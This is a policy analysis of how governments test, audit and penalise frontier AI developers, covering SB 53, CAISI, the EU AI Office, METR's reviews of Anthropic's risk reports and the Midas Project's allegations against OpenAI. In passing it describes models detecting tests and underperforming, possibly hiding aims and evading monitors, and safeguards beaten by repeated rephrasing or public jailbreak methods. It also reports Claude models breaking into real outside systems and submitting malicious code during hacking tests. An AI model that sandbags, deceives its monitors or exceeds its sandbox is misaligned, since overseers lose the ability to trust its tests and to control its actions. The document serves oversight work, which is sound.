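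Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). On December 1 Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws he expects to pass within months. A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably be the one to decide whether to call one. In November Becerra promised to work with the Legislature on "full incident reporting".

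## Government access to unreleased models

Even with full incident reporting, California officials would learn about many dangerous abilities only after a model had used them. To find out earlier, they need someone outside the company to test the model. Companies test their own models and write up the results, but a regulator who sees only the write-up has to accept the company's choice of tests and its interpretation of the results.

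A developer could accurately report that its model refused 98% of requests for help with making a pathogen, even if the safeguard is weak. If each rephrased request has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98^100). Officials with access to the model could test this by rephrasing requests themselves. From the developer's summary alone, they would not know how thoroughly the company's testers had tried to get around the safeguards, or whether the model refused because of its safeguards or because it lacked the information to answer.

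OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack, so a government test scheduled for the weeks before release would never have happened. For models that are meant for release, such a test would still come too late to prevent harm during internal deployment.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs solely because they trust the institution behind them. The same standard should apply to a developer's assurances about its own model.

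### Levels of access

"Access" can mean anything from an ordinary customer account to a desk in the developer's office. What a tester can find out depends on which of these the developer provides:

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What the tester can find out | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The ability to send requests and read replies, as a customer does | Whether the safeguards stop a determined user | Abilities behind the safeguards |
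| Queries with safeguards off | A version with few or no refusals and filters | What the model could do for a thief, or for a user who got past the safeguards | Abilities that the model does not show during a test |
| Internal workings and weights | The model itself, which the tester can retrain and whose calculations the tester can examine | Whether further training brings out more ability; whether the model acts differently when it detects a test | How staff use the model; past incidents |
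| Training records and staff | Logs, training data, incident files and interviews | Who uses the model, what has gone wrong, how the company protects the weights | Anything that staff did not record and do not mention |

A tester needs to query a model both with and without its safeguards to interpret either result. If the model with safeguards refuses 190 of 200 biology questions and answers ten correctly, the tester can't tell how many of the other 190 it could answer. If the version without safeguards then answers 150 correctly, the tester knows that only the safeguards keep users from getting most of those answers. Someone who stole the weights could probably remove the refusals with a little extra training, so the second result better indicates how much harm a theft could do.

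Models often detect that they are being tested, and access to their weights helps researchers address this. Researchers can look for internal signs that a model has detected a test, suppress them, and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also train the model briefly on a task to check whether it had been underperforming. These methods are imperfect, so finding no problem reduces the concern but does not eliminate it.

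Testing a model cannot reveal how its developer behaves. A regulator who wanted to know why OpenAI let an ExploitGym run continue after the June 27 alert would need access to the records of that decision and the people who made it.

### What SB 53 puts on paper

SB 53 gives officials documents and no access to models. O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three kinds. The table adds details from the statute:

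| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | When | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers, for the public | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | Redacted passages; any threshold or test that the company has not chosen to adopt |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, for the public; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the release of a new or substantially changed model | Redacted passages; the full tests behind the summaries |
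| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers, for Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and explains in writing | The assessment itself; any risk that the company did not assess |

The framework that SB 53 requires has to explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it makes its staff follow the rules. It also has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the company sets its own thresholds, and the law doesn't impose a minimum. Two companies could therefore both comply with frameworks that differ greatly in strictness.

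SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those reasons allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is better than silent omission because readers can see that something is missing. But the law does not require the developer to send the unredacted text to Cal OES, so officials may at first have only the version the public sees.

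Outside testing is optional under SB 53. As CSIS notes, the final text requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says California's approach lets government bodies verify what companies claim, but this overstates their ability to verify claims about capabilities. Cal OES can compare a company's documents with one another and with its incident reports, and the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives no state official the right to test a model. The Carnegie report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

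### Who can test a model now

Three of the four main arrangements for government testing depend on the developer's consent:

| Arrangement | Right or favour? | How long before release? | Are internal models covered? | Can a bad result delay release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Favour | Before release, with no published minimum | If the developer offers them | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
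| Federal framework of June 2026 | Favour | Up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model | Possibly, but the access period depends on a planned release | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
| UK AI Security Institute | Favour | Before release, by arrangement | If the developer offers them | Only if the developer chooses to wait |
| EU AI Office | Right, enforceable since August 2026 | No set period; usually after release | Only if the internal use counts as placing the model on the market | Usually too late to delay it, but the Commission can restrict or recall the model |

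**CAISI.** The American centre has agreements with five developers. Its parent agency, NIST, announced those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI have worked with the centre since 2024, and a spokesperson said those partnerships continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The centre has since been renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name probably changed because President Trump had told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

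By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased and others after release. NIST gives no breakdown. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI can often measure what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. NIST's announcement does not mention access to weights or training records.

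These tests are useful and probably the best that any American official has, but they cover only the companies that agree to them. Meta, which has since disclosed a containment failure, was not among the five participating companies in May. A partner could presumably also withhold an experimental model, and CAISI might never learn that it existed.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a second voluntary scheme. Agencies first develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government systems, uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government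 access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it. The government also gets access at most 30 days before the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Suppose staff start using a model on January 5 and the developer plans to give it to partners on April 20. The government's access would begin on March 21 at the earliest, after 75 days of internal use. If the developer planned no release, the access period would never start.

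An earlier version of the order would have allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). In the example, testing would then have started on January 20, about two weeks after staff began to use the model. Cutting the period from 90 to 30 days therefore removed most of the order's value for overseeing internal deployment.

The agencies may have set different terms in the framework, but the public can't check. They met the August 1 deadline, but the White House then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials went through the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. CBS News' *White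 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed another voluntary agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of making these steps law.

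The White House published deadlines on December 3. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form a safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The White House published no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord could place outside auditors at Meta and other developers, which would be an advance, but they will work for the companies. None of the published deadlines requires a company to give government testers access to an unreleased model.

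**The United Kingdom.** Leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that governments would help test models before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded that year as the AI Safety Institute, has worked on this basis since. Like CAISI, it depends on developers for access and cannot block a release. Because it can share work with its American counterpart, the two governments were able to test the same unreleased model in 2024.

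**The European Union.** The AI Office is the only one of the four bodies with a legal right to access a model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents are not enough to establish whether the company complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

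This right could extend to the deeper levels of access, though a company might dispute how much the phrase about technical means covers. But the AI Office will usually use the power late. It has to consult the member states' AI Board before an evaluation, and it may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests. The Act does not require a company to hand over a finished model for testing and wait for the result. For models that never reach the market, the office would first have to show that the Act's research exemption does not apply.

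The voluntary Code of Practice partly fills the gap because its signatories agree to outside evaluation. According to CSIS, a company may skip that evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. The first exception needs scrutiny because the company itself judges whether the models are similar.

### A test before release

The American and British institutes published the results of a joint test in November 2024 as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Its scores are too old to be a good guide to current models, but it shows the whole sequence from access to release more clearly than most government tests do.

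The two teams tested the model separately before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024. The tests covered four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. The teams compared it with other models, including OpenAI's o1-preview. In one hacking test, the American team gave the model 40 public exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. It solved 32.5% of them, while the best comparison model solved 35%, so the new release did not seem to add much danger in this area.

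The American testers used publicly known methods for getting around the model's safeguards, and in most cases the model gave answers it should have withheld. The institutes noted that other developers' models had similar weaknesses, and that they had tested only one version of the safeguards with limited time and resources. Anthropic might have had further defences around the released product.

The institutes published their findings on November 19, four weeks after the release. Neither could have made Anthropic delay the release. Going ahead may have been right given the model's modest abilities, but the same procedure would apply to a more capable model. Officials who knew that such a model was dangerous could only try to persuade the developer to hold it back.

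### Pressure without a legal power

White House persuasion can be forceful. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). CSIS reports that on June 12 the government went further and used export controls to block people who are not American citizens from accessing Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

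Voluntary testing can lead to compulsory measures under laws written for other purposes. This offers a catastrophic-risk regulator limited reassurance, because export controls address who may use a model and would do little about an American company that used a dangerous model internally. Companies also cannot predict how the government will respond to a given test result, and the least cautious may decide it is safer not to volunteer.

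### Security, delay and misuse by the state

Testing a model before release exposes it to more people, some of whom may be careless or work for a rival government. The risk depends on the level of access. A tester who sends queries to the developer's servers never holds the weights, so cannot lose them. For deeper tests, officials can go to the developer, as METR's researchers did when they spent six days at OpenAI. The June order also makes access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats. With these precautions, the added risk is probably small compared with the risk from a company's hundreds of employees, unless a government insists on keeping a copy.

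Security is also an argument for secrecy, but it applies to only some of the details. Officials have good reason to classify the questions in a hacking benchmark, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. That reason does not apply to the length of the test, the levels of access or the steps that follow a bad result. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. The White House largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview, and a coalition from the left and right has asked it to publish the text.

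Companies worry most about delay. A developer can lose its lead over a competitor in a month, and hospitals and banks may have to wait for a security tool they need. But a test delays a release only if it starts late. In the example above, testers who began on January 5, when staff did, would have had 105 days before the partners received the model. They could also run short tests on checkpoints during training and use the last weeks to test whatever had changed. This would take some of the developer's staff time and computing power, which a large company can spare.

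Misuse by the state is a more serious objection, because a spy agency might want a model without safeguards. The NSA would set the threshold for covered models and have an obvious interest in using them. The Pentagon has already fought with Anthropic over safeguards. After the company resisted demands to loosen its limits on military use, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. The dispute led to lawsuits, and Claims Journal wrote in May that it might complicate any testing agreement with Anthropic.

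Testers could work apart from the officials who would use the model. The June order allows limits on how the government uses a model it receives, and CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is not a military or intelligence agency. But the separation looks weaker than it did in May. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and raised concerns about the centre's independence.

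A legal right of access could protect companies better than the current voluntary agreements do, if the law limited testers to safety testing, required them to delete any copies and let developers challenge misuse in court. Under a voluntary agreement, a company that objects can withdraw its model, but if it also sells to the government, it risks losing that business. Anthropic took that risk over military use, and the Pentagon and the president then ordered a six-month phase-out of its tools.

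## The people who test and audit models

Officials who have a developer's risk assessment, or even access to its model, still have to work out whether the developer's conclusion is right. In spring 2026 METR, the nonprofit that later studied the Hugging Face attack, checked part of a report on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

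METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR's own tests suggested that the model wasn't capable enough, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. An official who could only read the report would have had no good way to tell whether its conclusion was false or just poorly supported.

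### From a report to a judgment

A reviewer first works out what the developer is arguing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. Its section on misalignment, which means a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend, makes eight main claims. Roughly, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive bad aims that nobody has noticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop most attempts at serious harm. If a model did have such aims, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends mainly on the first two claims.

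The reviewer also has to ask whether the claims could all fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden aim and a 10% chance that monitoring misses what it does. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But a model that can hide its aims during tests can probably also evade a monitor, so the chance of both could be as high as 10%.

Checking the numbers is more routine. Suppose 15 employees answer a survey and all of them say that a model cannot replace a researcher. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 18% of all staff could still think it can. Wrongly counting a missing sixteenth answer as a "no" lowers that only to 17%, so the small sample is a much bigger problem in this example than the counting error.

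To repeat a test, a reviewer needs the same model version, the same software tools, enough computing power and a secure place to run it. Testers can also cause incidents themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute says no harm resulted.

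Finding what a company has left out is the hardest part, because the company may not know either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. METR's request therefore helped expose the gap before METR had read anything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that Anthropic also went eleven months without noticing a gap in the coverage of one of its classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous requests.

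Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious. At one minute each, reviewing those 9.2 million would take a person about 85 working years. A regulator would therefore also need AI for this work, and should preferably not depend on a model from the company under review.

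The table sets out what each part of the work requires:

| Task | People | Equipment and access |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the argument | Risk analysts; specialists in biology, hacking and AI training | The unredacted report; answers to written questions |
| Check and repeat tests | Statisticians and machine-learning engineers | The exact model, with and without safeguards; chips; secure test environments |
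| Look for omissions | Investigators and data engineers | Raw logs, incident files, interviews with staff, and AI tools to search the records |
| Reach a judgment | Senior reviewers whom the company cannot overrule | Time, and freedom to publish |

METR has had some of this access. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

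### What METR made of the August report

METR had much less to work with when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called the work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

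SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low" because of the hacking incidents. The assessment covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor, "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff were already using heavily.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

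The review's reassurance is therefore short-lived. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, a more capable model could raise it even if Anthropic's safeguards don't get worse. METR (2026) prefers to assess a whole company periodically instead of checking each model at release. This suits a company that uses its best models internally for months, provided the assessments are frequent enough.

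Examples that appeared only in the internal version led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and even METR's review could not include the examples.

Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the review criticised the company for completely redacting one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published anyway. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but a regulator could use its comments to decide what to ask for.

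METR had far more access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its August report, Anthropic said it had not yet reached its warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

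Readers can check little of METR's reasoning on that subject because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern because faster competitors could add to the danger. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

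Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She wants outside scientists to be able to judge the evaluators as well as the companies, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. If she is right, an oversight body needs researchers who can design new experiments, not just compliance officers with a checklist.

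Developers can partly reconcile publication with secrecy by giving the regulator more information than they give the public. Khan (2026) proposes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that developers file a confidential, unredacted report so that someone can check whether the public one is complete. But the regulator would need people who could understand the unredacted version.

### How many people the overseers have

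New York's DIGIT office had only just begun hiring in September 2026. Cal OES mainly prepares for fires, earthquakes and other disasters, and AI is a small addition to that work. It has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53. According to the author notes in Ziosi, another of the study's writers has gone to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, which shows how strong the competition for such specialists is.

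The national bodies are larger, though these figures are at least a year old. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office had around 125 people that year, but its safety unit was only one of several. Congress provided about $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024.

Nuclear power has a much bigger regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had nearly 3,000 staff in 2024 and a budget of just under $1 billion to oversee 94 power reactors and many other users of nuclear material. It stations inspectors permanently at each nuclear power plant, so they see daily operations without waiting for the company to report.

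AI oversight probably doesn't need thousands of people yet, because there are few frontier developers. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and ten people need six weeks to test each one. That is 1,200 person-weeks of work a year, or about 27 full-time staff. Testing internal models, following up incidents and reading risk reports might double or triple that number. A government could afford such a team, but it would have to compete with the developers for staff and pay for chips and secure test environments.

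Even mandatory testing would be weaker if the testing team were too small. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate frontier models before release. Khan points out that the plan would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish only ten of the 20 tests in the example on time, developers could release the other ten models without a government result.

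Khan also doubts the assumption in OpenAI's plan that the country needs to build a private industry of assessors to examine about five companies. A government team might be faster and more independent. It could also use classified intelligence and government weapons experts, although agencies would first have to arrange clearances and ways to share the information.

### Audits by private firms

So far, American states have relied mainly on private auditors. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. California and New York dropped similar requirements, in New York's case after fierce opposition, according to CSIS. Their final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used outside assessors, as would a pending Massachusetts bill. Michigan's bill would make audits compulsory.

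An audit's value depends on what the auditor has to check. OpenAI's federal plan also includes annual audits, which Khan says would test whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. If Illinois auditors take an equally narrow view, a company with a lax framework could pass easily. Even a narrow audit could be useful, though, because an auditor could find out whether the monitoring a company describes is really running, which few outsiders can do now.

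An annual audit also comes too late for many decisions. A developer could start using a model internally in February, replace it in September and be audited in December. The auditor could still find out what went wrong, but could not prevent it.

California set up a voluntary scheme when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Senator McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, says it takes effect on January 1, but the agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria. CIO Dive reports that on the same day as SB 813, Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence.

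The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, sound methods and protection against conflicts of interest. It will write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, for instance after misleading statements or cybersecurity lapses. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will help develop the criteria.

SB 813 does not require developers to use one of these organisations, but it gives them a modest reason to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, the court must treat an audit that meets the standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version would have gone further by creating a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards.

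The law also gives officials very little information about models. Each designated organisation must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to tell the state what it found at any company. Cal OES might therefore know which auditors are competent without learning that one of them had found a dangerous model.

### When developers choose and pay their auditors

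SB 813 lets a company pay market rates to the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents the most direct form of pressure, but an auditor that writes a harsh report will still worry about whether the company will hire it again.

Financial auditing shows how serious conflicts of interest can become. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the lead partner on an audit to change every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

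Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and inspectors still find many faults. In 2023 the board estimated that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure also doesn't separate problems caused by the fees from those caused by ordinary carelessness.

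*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence about payment. It reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the researchers worked with the state regulator to change the pollution audit rules for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the regulator made all the changes together, the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Repeating a smoke measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgment about an AI model.

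METR has ties to the companies it reviews. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The essay notes that METR has a staff of about 35, accepts valuable free model use from AI companies, and acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and that Anthropic is free to end the arrangement. It also objects to a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.

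The essay goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR has published several unwelcome findings about Anthropic, including the miscounted survey and the threshold that the company may already have crossed. But METR probably would not meet the independence rules for financial auditors, and its published criticisms don't show what a reviewer with fewer ties to the company would have added. The essay is most convincing about revocable access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to bank supervisors, but a bank can't revoke its supervisors' access.

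The Gujarat rules would be a good start for AI audits. A state could assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from fees collected from developers, and have a second team repeat some of their work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already gets most of its budget from the industry it regulates, and New York will charge large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act. Auditors could also send their findings directly to the regulator and wait a year or two before taking a job with a company they have audited.

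Randomly assigning auditors works best when many are qualified, and few are qualified to audit AI. If only three firms can do the work, each developer will soon know them all, and every change of auditor will give more people access to the developer's secrets. For now, states could reasonably have assigned private auditors check routine controls and a government team test the models for dangerous capabilities.

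## Powers to investigate, fine and stop developers

If a government team found a dangerous ability in a model, someone would still need the legal power to act on it. Officials might demand information from the developer, punish a false or missing report, order the developer to change its practices, or delay or withdraw the model. The three American state laws mainly let officials punish developers. The EU AI Act provides all four powers, though they are much weaker for models that never reach the market.

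### Who holds each power

| Law | Demand information | Punish | Order a change | Delay or withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can use older subpoena powers | The attorney general, who must prove a breach in court | Nobody under this law | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | The DIGIT office, for registration and whatever its rules add; the attorney general, under older powers | The attorney general, for a missing report or false statement; DIGIT, for failure to register | DIGIT can require a company to correct its registration | Nobody on safety grounds, though a large developer must register before it operates in the state |
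| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors from 2028; the attorney general, under older powers | Probably the attorney general, as in the other two states | Nobody, as far as safety is concerned | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, by formal request | The Commission, if a company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | The Commission, to end a breach or reduce a serious systemic risk | The Commission, where "necessary and appropriate" |

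Under the penalty section of California's SB 53, copied in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does not publish or submit a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but this section sets no penalty for those that don't.

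A false statement is harder to prove than a missing report. The attorney general has to show that the company said something materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. The law excuses a reasonable statement made in good faith. An executive who wrongly called a test environment secure might therefore escape a penalty if engineers had told her it was secure.

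The European Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. It must hear the company's side first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also tell a company to comply with the Act. It can demand measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls these demands "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined.

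### What a fine costs a large developer

Take a developer that earns $10 billion in each 92-day quarter, or $40 billion a year. It takes in about $4.5 million an hour.

| Penalty | Amount | Share of one quarter's revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.01% | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, maximum for a later violation | $3 million | 0.03% | 40 minutes |
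| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $1.2 billion | 12% | 11 days |

California would have to prove 1,200 violations, each at the maximum penalty, to match the European figure. If a risk assessment cost $2 million, a company that cared only about money would skip it and pay the California fine. Most companies also care about their reputation, and a proven violation could help people who sue them later, so a small fine still deters them somewhat.

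The European figure is a ceiling, and when the Commission sets a fine it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The fine for filing a report a week late would probably be far less than $1.2 billion. The Act bases the ceiling on turnover from the previous financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If the developer in the example had earned a third as much that year, the ceiling would be $400 million. For small companies the limit is €15 million, because the Act applies whichever figure is higher.

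### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own safety frameworks.

The earlier one, in February 2026, was about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework requires those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model could not do. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A court would have to decide whether a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting.

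The second accusation is stronger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published a new framework in May to comply with the law. Under the framework, OpenAI is to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, so it alleges at least three violations.

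OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face.

Anyone can see that the published reports omit the tiers. Whether this breaks the law is less clear, because OpenAI may have assigned tiers internally. The attorney general could find out whether it did by demanding the internal assessments. Leaving out loss of control could breach SB 53's separate duty to publish risk summaries at release.

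California does not appear to have brought a case over either accusation. If it proved all three violations alleged in the second, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because outsiders can spot a breach of a framework with exact tiers, but would find it very hard to catch a company that promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards".

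### Investigations of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

Authorities responded to the 2026 incidents mostly with laws that predate frontier AI:

| Authority | What it had done by early December 2026 | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Republican state attorneys general | Sent OpenAI a warning letter | State and federal consumer law |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, served subpoenas and sued OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
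| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an investigation and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | FTC Act |
| European Commission | Requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic | EU AI Act |

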